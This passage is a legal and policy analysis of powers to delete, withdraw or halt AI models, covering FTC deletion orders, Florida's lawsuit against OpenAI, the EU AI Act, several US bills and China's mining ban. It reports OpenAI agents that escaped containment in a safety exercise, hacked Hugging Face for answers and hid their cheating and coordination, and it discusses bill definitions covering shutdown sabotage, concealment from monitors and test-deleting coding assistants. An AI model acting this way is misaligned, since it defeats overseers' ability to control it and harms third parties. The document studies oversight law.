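A consumer-protection agency could allege deception if a developer advertised a model as safe or well tested when it was not. That would justify an order to correct the claims and warn users. Deletion would be harder to defend, because the developer would have used deception to sell the model, not to build it.

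The FTC's authority over unfair practices looks more promising. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The words "likely to cause" would let the FTC act before anyone is hurt, and people whose bank has been hacked with the help of an AI model could hardly have avoided the injury. The Rite Aid case is the nearest precedent because the injury in that case came from what the system did to people.

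A case against a frontier model would still differ greatly from the Rite Aid case. Rite Aid's own staff acted on the false matches, whereas in a hacking case the attacker would be an outsider misusing the product. The model's benefits would also count for much more, since millions of people use these models for ordinary work and some use them to defend networks. A regulator might succeed in suspending the model until its safeguards improved, but it would struggle to show that deletion was necessary.

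None of these four companies fought deletion before a judge, so their cases did not test the limits of the power. Cambridge Analytica did not appear, and the others settled. Everalbum waived judicial review as part of its settlement. A developer with a model worth billions of dollars would have a strong reason to contest a deletion order in court.

The existing rule could also cover frontier models by accident. Developers train on enormous collections of data, and a rule covering any model built "in whole or in part" on unlawful data would apply even if only a small fraction of a model's data was unlawful. Officials who feared a model, or disliked its maker, might find it easier to look for bad data than to prove danger. That would bring back the problem of arbitrary power that Anthropic's supporters saw in the Commerce Department's letter. A court might well refuse to order a vast model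 destroyed over a few files, but the FTC's wording sets no minimum amount of unlawful data.

### Florida's request to stop new models

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Prosecutors had by then read the ChatGPT conversations of the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025. Uthmeier's claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance. On 28 September he went back to the Highlands County circuit court and asked for a temporary injunction, a binding order that would apply while the case continues. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) lists what he wants OpenAI to do:

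- develop new models only with safeguards and approval from an independent outside party;
- keep Florida minors off ChatGPT;
- collect no data from under-13s unless a parent has verifiably agreed and the company has properly checked ages;
- drop any claim that ChatGPT is safe, accurate or reliable, and show a warning about its risks at every login;
- prevent ChatGPT from claiming human feelings or consciousness, and from using the first person;
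- end the practice of drawing out conversations to hold users' attention.

Adults could keep using the current models. *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026), from the opinionated conservative outlet The Blaze, says existing models could remain active. This is consistent with the list of requests, which contains no demand to withdraw or delete anything. The Blaze also describes the first request as a ban on releasing new models in Florida, while the other reports describe a ban on developing them. A Florida judge could supervise a ban on release far more easily than a ban on development.

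Uthmeier's request would leave OpenAI's current models alone, although much of his evidence concerns systems that OpenAI had already built. *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that he cites the July break-in at Hugging Face, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an agent's access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal. If those incidents show that OpenAI cannot control its agents, they support restricting those agents at least as strongly as they support blocking their successors.

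Uthmeier also quotes Paul Christiano, a new OpenAI board member, who had said he saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He quotes Altman too, who had told the UN Security Council that companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that humans will keep control of them. Uthmeier concluded that OpenAI's leaders had "asked the government to tie them to the mast", but an injunction differs from what they had asked for because it would bind OpenAI and not its competitors. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* reports OpenAI's reply that rules should cover "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

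The legal standard is one of the main points in dispute. A party seeking a temporary injunction normally has to show that waiting for trial would cause irreparable harm. Uthmeier says this does not apply when the state enforces Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and that he needs to show only a substantial likelihood of winning. Even if he is right, his strongest claims are about how OpenAI marketed ChatGPT and what it did to protect children. Those claims support the requests about minors and advertising well, but they support a halt to model training much less, because OpenAI does not deceive anyone in Florida by training a model it has not released.

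It is also unclear whether the court's order could apply to the training. The provision Uthmeier relies on makes an injunction "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware doubts that it would apply outside Florida. Courts can sometimes order a company to change what it does elsewhere, but a judge using this statute would have to explain how it covers a training run in another state. An order against offering new models to people in Florida would have a stronger legal basis. OpenAI could also comply with it more easily than Anthropic could have sorted its users by nationality, because companies can estimate a user's location.

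OpenAI tried to move the lawsuit to federal court, but in September Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back to state court. She decided that the federal court lacked jurisdiction over state consumer-protection claims and that federal law had not completely displaced them, according to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026). On 6 October the request for an injunction was before state Judge Heather Beato. A later article, *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* (Hindustan Times), still described it as a request and mentioned no ruling.

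OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models three days before Uthmeier filed. An injunction granted that week would have had little practical effect until OpenAI wanted to resume training, when it would have needed an outsider's approval.

Other states have followed Florida. On 14 October the attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Their demands include a limit on developing models that can improve themselves unless OpenAI can ensure that these are aligned with human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). A judge would find that condition hard to apply because there is no agreed test for it. Some of the states also want OpenAI to delete personal information that they say it collected unlawfully from minors, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman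 put profits before safety?* (2026). If OpenAI trained on any of that information, the states could cite the FTC's older orders in asking for the resulting models to be deleted too.

Nine lawsuits in nine state courts could easily produce conflicting orders about the same software. The Trump administration wants to avoid such conflicts, and the president called for a single, "minimally burdensome" national standard in a December 2025 executive order.

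### What deleting a frontier model would involve

Everalbum had 90 days to remove its face recognition models. A developer ordered to delete a model that serves millions of people would need to take at least six steps.

1. **Decide which files count.** Besides the finished weights there are rounded copies and checkpoints, which are snapshots that developers save during training. A checkpoint from the last days of training is nearly the finished model. If the developer keeps the training data and code, it can also make a close substitute.
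2. **Remove the working copies.** A popular service runs many copies of a model in several data centres. Switching off the chips clears their memory, but each site normally keeps the weights on disk so that it can restart quickly. Researchers inside the company may have further copies for experiments.
3. **Deal with the backups.** Companies often lock their backups for a fixed period so that a hacker or a careless employee cannot erase them. The developer can wait for the period to end. If it encrypted the backups, it can destroy the key, which makes every copy locked with that key unreadable at once. Destroying the key does nothing about a copy that somebody has already decrypted.
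4. **Reach the other holders.** Cloud companies may store the weights in order to sell access to the model, and licensees or outside testers may have copies too. The order has to bind these firms directly or require the developer to find and instruct them, as Rite Aid had to do.
5. **Trace the fine-tuned descendants.** Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further for a particular job. Most of what the descendant can do comes from the original, so deleting only the parent leaves much of the capability in place. Some customers store just a small file of adjustments, which is useless without the parent.
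6. **Decide what to do about imitators.** A developer can train a new model on the answers of an old one, a technique called distillation. The imitator contains none of the original weights, and another company may own it.

The FTC's "in whole or in part" wording would clearly cover fine-tuned descendants and might cover models trained to imitate the original. Applied to a dangerous model, it would require deleting a descendant that had lost the ability to hack, but would not cover an unrelated model that could hack just as well. A safety order would do better to require the owner of each descendant to test it for the capability that caused the concern. This would be more work for officials than tracing ancestry, and some owners would not come forward.

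The developer may also have a legal duty to keep the model. OpenAI faces dozens of private lawsuits over suicides, mental health crises and violence, and the families may need the version of ChatGPT that produced the conversations as evidence. The Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum orders made exceptions for legal duties to preserve material. Everalbum had to tell the agency exactly what it was keeping and why, and to swear that it had destroyed the material within 30 days after the duty ended. For a dangerous model, this exception would be a serious weakness unless a court or another custodian held the evidence copy under tight security. Lawmakers would have to settle the same conflict between destroying a model and preserving evidence in any statute that makes developers preserve or destroy weights.

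It is hard to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. A developer can provide logs of deleted files, records of destroyed encryption keys and statements from its cloud providers, and an inspector can check that these are consistent, but someone could still have a copy on a portable drive.

Tracing a model's descendants is easier, provided the investigator can see the weights. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only slightly, so the two models remain much more alike than two trained separately. If the suspect model is available only through a company's servers, the investigator can compare only its answers. Similar answers are weaker evidence, because two developers may have trained on the same public text, or one may have trained on the other's output. Neither method can identify a copy unless somebody is using it or has handed it over.

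A government could reduce the problem by preparing before it needs to delete anything. If a developer keeps a register of every copy from the start of training, encrypts all of them and limits who can decrypt them, whoever carries out a later deletion order will have a list to work from. A register made after the order arrives will probably miss forgotten copies, and it lets a dishonest company omit one.

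### Why nobody can recall open weights

This process fails at the fourth step for open-weight models, because the developer does not know who else has copies. Users copy the files to other sites, round the weights to make them smaller, fine-tune them, and publish the results under new names. A copy on a private machine can run without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot switch it off remotely.

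A state could still order the developer and the large hosting sites to take the files down, and forbid cloud companies from running them. This would deter casual users and law-abiding businesses. It would do much less to stop a criminal group or a foreign government, which may have saved the files on the day they appeared and would have no reason to return them. The developer could withdraw the licence, but anyone who ignored this would still have a working model.

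Theft can put a hosted model in the same position. Forrest makes this point about any model whose weights become known, whether or not the developer meant to publish them. She also expects competitors to match the most capable models before long. Even complete deletion of one developer's model may therefore help only until others catch up. A delay of a few months could still be valuable if defenders used it to repair the software that the model can attack.

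The limits of recall are the best argument for advance approval, the part of Florida's request that looks most extreme. A regulator that must approve models in advance can refuse one while there is only one developer to deal with and before anyone has published the weights. But it has to judge the model's dangers before anyone has used the model in the world, and it can delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

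## Legal powers to withdraw a model: the EU AI Act and bills in the US Congress

The US officials who acted against Fable 5 and Everalbum relied on laws that Congress had written for other purposes. The European Union's AI Act was written for AI, and it lets officials demand withdrawal or recall, among other measures. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce this part of the law since 2 August 2026. Members of the US Congress have proposed several comparable powers, but Congress has enacted none of them.

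### The European Commission's power

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address what the Act calls systemic risk. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists harms that include nuclear and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and systems that escape human control. National authorities handle most other AI systems, but the Commission's AI Office enforces the duties on general-purpose models itself and can therefore act against a model in all 27 member states.

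The Act sets out a sequence of steps:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over documents and explain how it complies.
2. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk.
3. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
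4. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the Commission can demand that a model be withdrawn or recalled if this is necessary and appropriate. Surprisingly, it can demand measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has also raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. A court reviewing a withdrawal or recall would probably still ask why a milder step would not have worked, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

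The power is stronger than the word "request" suggests, because a provider that refuses can be fined. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that is €1.5 billion. A provider that earned more than this from the model in Europe might find it more profitable to pay one fine and keep the model on the market, but the Commission could then open a new case against it.

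Withdrawal under the Act ends a model's supply only in the EU. The provider keeps the weights and can still sell the model elsewhere. Publishing a model under an open licence does not exempt its provider from the systemic-risk duties, as the news site Arab48 explained in October, but the Commission, like anyone else, would have no realistic way to recall open weights.

The Commission has so far used only the first of these steps in public. In late August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two sets. One went to developers and covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. A request gathers evidence and does not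 mean that the Commission has found a breach. In early December, Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* still treated these requests as the guide to what the AI Office expects. There is no public sign that the Commission has asked anyone to withdraw a model.

On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a journalist asked the European Commission whether the Act was any use against them. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to raise recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU, which it would have to establish before withdrawing any.

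### The AI Kill Switch Act

Rep. Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. The text his office published, dated ten days earlier, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order an AI system slowed or stopped. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. It covers a company only if the company runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A cloud company that sells access to another firm's model could meet all three conditions. A developer that only publishes weights for download probably could not, and neither could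 a start-up with a dangerous model and few customers. The Secretary would have to revise these definitions by rule within 90 days and then every year, considering how developers release their weights, so later definitions could cover more of these companies.

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of event count:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
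- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Unintended conduct is the only kind of covered incident that must cause harm to qualify, and the bill defines loss of control very broadly. Its examples are serious, such as a system that gains unauthorised access to its own weights or subverts a shutdown mechanism. But a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug has arguably also pursued an unintended goal. An official who disliked a developer could probably find a covered incident in its routine bug reports. The main restraint is that the order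 must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

The bill is much less useful against misuse by people. If a user gets past a model's safeguards and learns how to attack a bank, no covered incident has occurred until the damage reaches $100 million or ten people die. Homeland Security could not have used the bill for the order against Fable 5, because the worry then was about a technique that nobody was known to have used in an attack.

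Companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down completely. When writing the rules, the Secretary would also have to consider requiring a graduated response to a credible risk of an incident. A company might first slow the system or reduce its computing power, then disable a particular capability, and only later suspend or shut down the whole system. It could also move whatever depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, which partly addresses the objection that essential services may depend on the model.

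The bill's graduated measures apply when there is a credible risk, but the Secretary can give orders only after an incident has occurred, so until then the company decides.

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of how the system ran), notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must verify compliance by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. Under the June order, by contrast, outsiders had no way to check whether Anthropic's foreign staff had stopped using the models internally. The Secretary must also send Congress a report on each order, although the bill sets no deadline.

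The maximum fine is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, both after notice and a hearing. For a company that barely meets the $500 million revenue condition, one day at the higher rate would equal about two weeks' revenue from the system. The largest developers could afford to pay that rate for much longer. The higher rate also applies to the duty to preserve weights, so a company that deleted its model after receiving an order would face the same maximum as one that kept it running.

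### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face breach?

The July breach at Hugging Face is a good test of the bill because it appears to have involved both concealment and loss of control, which the bill is meant to stop. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company to find answers for their assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions.

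However, the bill excludes anything that occurs in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill's definition requires a controlled environment. Agents that were breaking into an outside company had plainly left any controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the whole episode was a structured test that went wrong.

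The argument should fail, because the exclusion exists to let companies provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without risking a shutdown order, and that purpose does not cover an attack on a third party. But a department that wanted to act within hours would first have to settle the point with its lawyers. A simpler rule would exclude only behaviour whose effects stay inside the test. The published text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, so the drafters probably did not have this case in mind.

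A second problem is that the bill might not cover unreleased models. OpenAI as a company clearly sells AI systems to others and earns far more than $500 million from them, but a model still under test has no outside customers and earns nothing. If a court applied the conditions to each model separately, the bill would cover a dangerous model only after its sales over a full calendar year had reached the threshold. The EU's power has a similar limit, because a provider can withdraw or recall only a model it has put on the market.

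The reporting deadline is also too slow for such a case, since a company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, so the government might not have heard from the company until about a month after the attack.

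### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

A second House bill would let officials act earlier, before a model leaves the company that developed it. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. Most of the bill is about published safety plans and licensed outside assessors, but Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

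The trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk", which requires a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, an outside assessor who finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

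The July breach was the kind of cyberattack the bill covers, but it is less certain that it was serious enough. The Secretary would have had to find that the agents, if they continued or tried again, might well cause $1 billion of damage. That fear would have been reasonable, since the agents had just broken into a major company, but OpenAI could have disputed it.

The bill also deals with copies and imitations better than the FTC's orders did. An emergency order would automatically apply to versions that the developer had fine-tuned, rounded or merged with another model, and to later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them. A stranger who downloaded the weights and altered them independently would not be bound.

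Unlike Lutnick's letters, an order under section 8 would have to describe the danger, state what would end the restriction and, if the developer could fix the problem, explain how. Section 8 would also become the only legal means for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have prevented the Fable 5 order, since officials could still have cited another ground, such as Chinese military intelligence.

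### Appeals and time limits

The two House bills protect developers in different ways.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Homeland Security | Commerce |
| Warning beforehand | None required | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent |
| Appeal to the department | Petition within 48 hours; decision within five days, and silence counts as refusal | Request a hearing within 10 days; decision within 30 days |
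| Expiry | None | At most 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable on a new finding |
| Court | D.C. Circuit; petition within 60 days | Federal district court in Washington, after a final order |
| Most severe penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations |

Under the Kill Switch Act, a company gets an answer faster, but from the department that issued the order. Asking the Secretary to reconsider does not suspend the order, and the bill sets no deadline or standard for the court. Because the order has no expiry date and the bill sets no conditions for lifting it, a company could fix the fault and still have to wait for the Secretary to choose to lift the order.

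The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the government at the hearing and requires it to show every 90 days that the danger still exists. Its weakness is that no court can review or suspend a provisional order before the Secretary issues a final one, unless the developer claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. Under the Act, Commerce could have imposed and lifted the 18-day controls on Fable 5 through a provisional order without ever having to defend them in court, though it would have had to give Anthropic written reasons at the start.

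Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained, would involve a judge much earlier. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, only federal judges in Washington could halt a model, and only the Commerce Department could ask them to. The thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage closely match those in the FRONTIER Act. Truthout, a left-wing outlet, calls the proposal lax and objects that AI companies might pay the evaluators. Anthropic, which lost two models on a Friday evening, has an obvious interest in requiring the government to get a judge's approval, but the idea has some merit. American judges can grant emergency orders within hours when they have to, though a judge would have to assess a technical claim about a secret model in that time, with little independent advice.

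### A bill to destroy superintelligence

Both House bills would suspend models and leave the files intact. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would have a new federal regulator supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also prohibit anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, and pause advanced AI development until the regulator had set rules. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 without releasing its full text.

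The sponsors' summary defines a prohibited system in two ways. The first is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The first definition could cover models already on sale, depending on how the regulator measured human performance.

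The sponsors' press release differs from the summary in ways that would matter to an owner. It describes a ban on systems that surpass human intelligence, a higher threshold than matching it. It also includes in the ban systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Under the summary, the regulator would instead supervise the removal of those abilities, so the owner of a model that resisted shutdown could apparently keep it after repairing it.

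Neither document defines "destruction", which might cover only the finished weights or also the checkpoints, training code and chips. Neither mentions seizure, forfeiture or payment to the owner. The penalties are up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. That phrase normally means dissolving the company, which would leave open who takes over its data centres and remaining models.

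### Keeping the weights or destroying them

The Kill Switch Act would make it an offence to destroy a model's weights after an order, while the Sanders and Casar bill would require the weights of the systems it bans to be destroyed.

The strongest reason to preserve weights is that officials make mistakes. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the day after Commerce lifted its controls. If officials had required it to delete the weights, Anthropic would have had to retrain the model, and a successful appeal would have achieved little because the court could not have restored them.

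To find out what went wrong, investigators need a working copy of the model. Logs record what it did on one occasion, but only a working copy lets them change the instructions and see whether it does the same thing again. They can also use the copy to test a proposed fix, look for the same fault in related models, and check the developer's account of the incident. People who were harmed may need the model as evidence against the developer.

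The main argument for destroying a model's weights is that they could be stolen. Barnett and colleagues rated the technology for securing weights as only medium in readiness, and the state could never regain control of a stolen copy of a dangerous model. A company that keeps a valuable model also has a continuing incentive to lobby for its return to use, and a later administration may agree. A government that takes custody of the weights may decide to use them itself, particularly if the model is good at attacking computer systems.

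A file of weights does nothing until someone loads it onto chips. Supporters of destruction sometimes worry that an AI system could escape from storage, but this is a weak argument for deleting an inactive copy. An encrypted copy on a disconnected drive is dangerous only if people release it because they are careless, are bribed or decide that the emergency is over. The risk depends on how many people have access to the copy and how long it exists.

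A developer can usually train a substitute, so destroying a model's weights only delays the return of its abilities. That delay may be well worth having if the model helps people make biological weapons, but it hardly matters if several competitors already offer the same abilities.

A law could combine the two approaches by applying them in sequence. The owner could lose access immediately, while an independent custodian held one encrypted copy until appeals and investigations were over. A court could then decide whether to return the model, keep it for research or have it destroyed. The custodian could split the decryption key among several bodies so that no single official or company could run the model.

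The Kill Switch Act leaves the weights with the company and sets neither security standards for the stored copy nor an end date for the duty to keep it. It also does not specify whether the company's researchers could run the preserved model while an order was in effect, so the Secretary would have to address that in each order.

### Who would bear the loss

Articles 92, 93 and 101 of the EU AI Act give a model's owner no right to compensation, and neither does the AI Kill Switch Act or section 8 of the FRONTIER Act. American owners might still have a constitutional claim for a taking, and they would have a better chance if the government destroyed a model than if it suspended one for 45 days.

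The procedures for suspending a model affect how much its owner can lose. A suspension that expires unless officials renew it has a rough maximum cost, which a company could insure against or explain to its lenders. An open-ended suspension could cost as much as deletion, since models lose value quickly when competitors release better ones.

Customers would have even less protection. The Kill Switch Act would give them notice as far as practicable, and the rules might also require a switch to an earlier version of the model. A switch would have helped a company like Legion LegalTech, which sued over the loss of Fable 5, much more than notice would. Neither House bill gives customers their own way to challenge an order, even though they may lose more in proportion to their size than the developer does.

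### Other proposals and the new Congress

Three further proposals would either act before a model is in use or apply to buildings instead of models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the government block the release of certain models, subject to challenge in federal court. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated the draft. They had published no text by mid-September, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported at the end of the month that it was unclear whether they could introduce a bill before the election.

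Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced S. 2938 in September 2025. It would set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI under the Secretary of Energy, and the U.S. Senate text counts publishing an open-source model as deploying it. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The third proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), dates from March and targets the construction of new data centres, so existing ones could continue to run dangerous models.

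Bills that have not passed expire when a Congress ends. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the FRONTIER Act pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Unless the outgoing Congress passes them in its last weeks, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January 2027.

The new Congress will be more receptive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The law firm describes some support in both parties for mandatory kill switches and even a ban on superintelligence, but questions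 how much a divided government can enact.

The main obstacle to the US bills is the president. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry and has encouraged companies to police themselves. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate even if every Democrat voted in favour.

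Democrats also have to decide which agency would hold the power. Lieu's bill would give it to Homeland Security, Obernolte's to Commerce, Hawley's to Energy, and the Sanders and Casar bill to a new cabinet agency. Each choice favours a different congressional committee. Some Democrats want a special committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. Cruz, who will lose his chairmanship, told reporters that taking the issue away from the existing committees "makes no sense". He also hoped that the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

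States may act first, since Democrats will also hold 30 governorships. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting for frontier models, but it does not appear to override state shutdown orders. So California could probably go ahead with its proposed power even if that bill became law. The Senate draft would override state AI laws more broadly.

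## China's closure of bitcoin mines and removal of foreign AI chips

China has acted against computing hardware, whereas the EU's powers and most of the American bills apply to models. In 2021 it banned bitcoin mining and closed most of what was then the world's largest mining industry. In late 2025, according to two unnamed sources, its regulators ordered the removal of foreign AI chips from some unfinished data centres. Neither order was based on a finding that the computing was dangerous in the way a hacking model might be, but they are the nearest precedents for closing an AI cluster, and five years of results from the mining ban are available.

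### Why China banned mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency that no central bank issues. Miners keep it running with machines that guess numbers until one meets a condition set by the software. The miner who finds one adds a batch of transactions to the public record and receives new coins. The network's total guessing speed, called the hashrate, is measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). An exahash is a billion billion guesses.

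Bitcoin's software issues coins at about the same rate however many machines take part, so miners compete mainly on the price of electricity. In China they set up in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia for coal power and in Sichuan for hydropower. Caixin's *Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown* (2021) put Xinjiang at 36% of China's mining capacity in April 2020 and Sichuan at 10%. Some local governments had tried to attract the mines with tax breaks and cheap power, often under the label of data centres or cloud computing.

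The central government justified reversing this by arguing that cryptocurrency trading threatened financial stability and that mining used too much energy. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) summarised the official view that mining uses a great deal of power, produces high carbon emissions and contributes little to the economy. Because this judgement applied to the whole industry, officials only had to establish that a site was a mine, without showing that it had done harm.

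### From the State Council to the power company

In May 2021 a financial committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, promised to crack down on bitcoin mining and trading. The provinces then acted one after another. By late May one region had opened a platform where the public could report companies that mined and, shortly afterwards, proposed tough penalties for them, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021).

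In June, Sichuan's energy bureau and its development and reform commission ordered the state-owned companies that generate and distribute electricity to stop supplying 26 mining farms. The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply* reports that the companies also had to extend their inspections to mines using privately supplied energy. Caixin reported that inspections had to be completed by 25 June. The public first learned of the order from documents circulating on social media, and a former miner confirmed it to Hong Kong Free Press (2021). State media later gave a milder account. China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021) described the 26 sites as suspected mines, which officials would close if they confirmed the suspicion.

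The national rules came in September, when the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning body, and ten other central authorities published a joint notice. It prohibited new mines and put existing ones in the category of industries that the state intends to eliminate. China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021) lists the measures concerning electricity:

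- generators, especially small hydropower plants, could not supply a mine through the grid or a private line;
- mines could not buy in the wholesale power market;
- mines still awaiting closure had to pay a higher price for electricity.

The notice set the surcharge at 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour and let provinces charge more. Inner Mongolia added 1 yuan and Sichuan 2 yuan, while a business would normally pay 0.6 to 0.8 yuan in total. Bitmain's Antminer S19, a standard mining machine, draws a little over three kilowatts. Running one for a year in Sichuan would have cost about $8,800 in surcharges, nearly twice the machine's resale price in late June 2021.

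Local officials had invited the miners in, but Beijing gave them a personal reason to comply by making the ban on new mines one of the criteria for judging how well they had saved energy. The state also owned most of the companies that sold electricity, so officials could shut down a mine by cutting its power, without having to find its owner, win a lawsuit or enter the building.

Miners who remained hid their operations. Inner Mongolia seized 10,100 machines from a warehouse in a government-run business park, the news site Forkast reported. In October, inspections in Zhejiang and Jiangsu found miners using the electricity of state-owned enterprises, according to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021). A month later the NDRC said it would focus on industrial-scale mines and state-owned bodies, and would consider punitive prices for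 people who mined on cheap household electricity (Ouyang 2021, *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway*).

Mining in data centres was hard to detect because a mine and an ordinary server hall look alike on an electricity bill. In June 2022 Shanghai's economy commission told every data-centre operator in the city to check its own sites, stop any mining by its customers, and sign a pledge not to take part. The city put the pledges on its public credit-record platform, and an operator that broke one faced higher power prices and a mark against its record. Operators, which can see what their customers install, did most of the inspecting.

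### Who bore the cost

The notice ended tax and financial support for mines and directed banks to recover their loans. It addressed some side effects of closure by calling for officials to handle workers' contracts and banks' collateral properly, but it provided no compensation for owners' losses.

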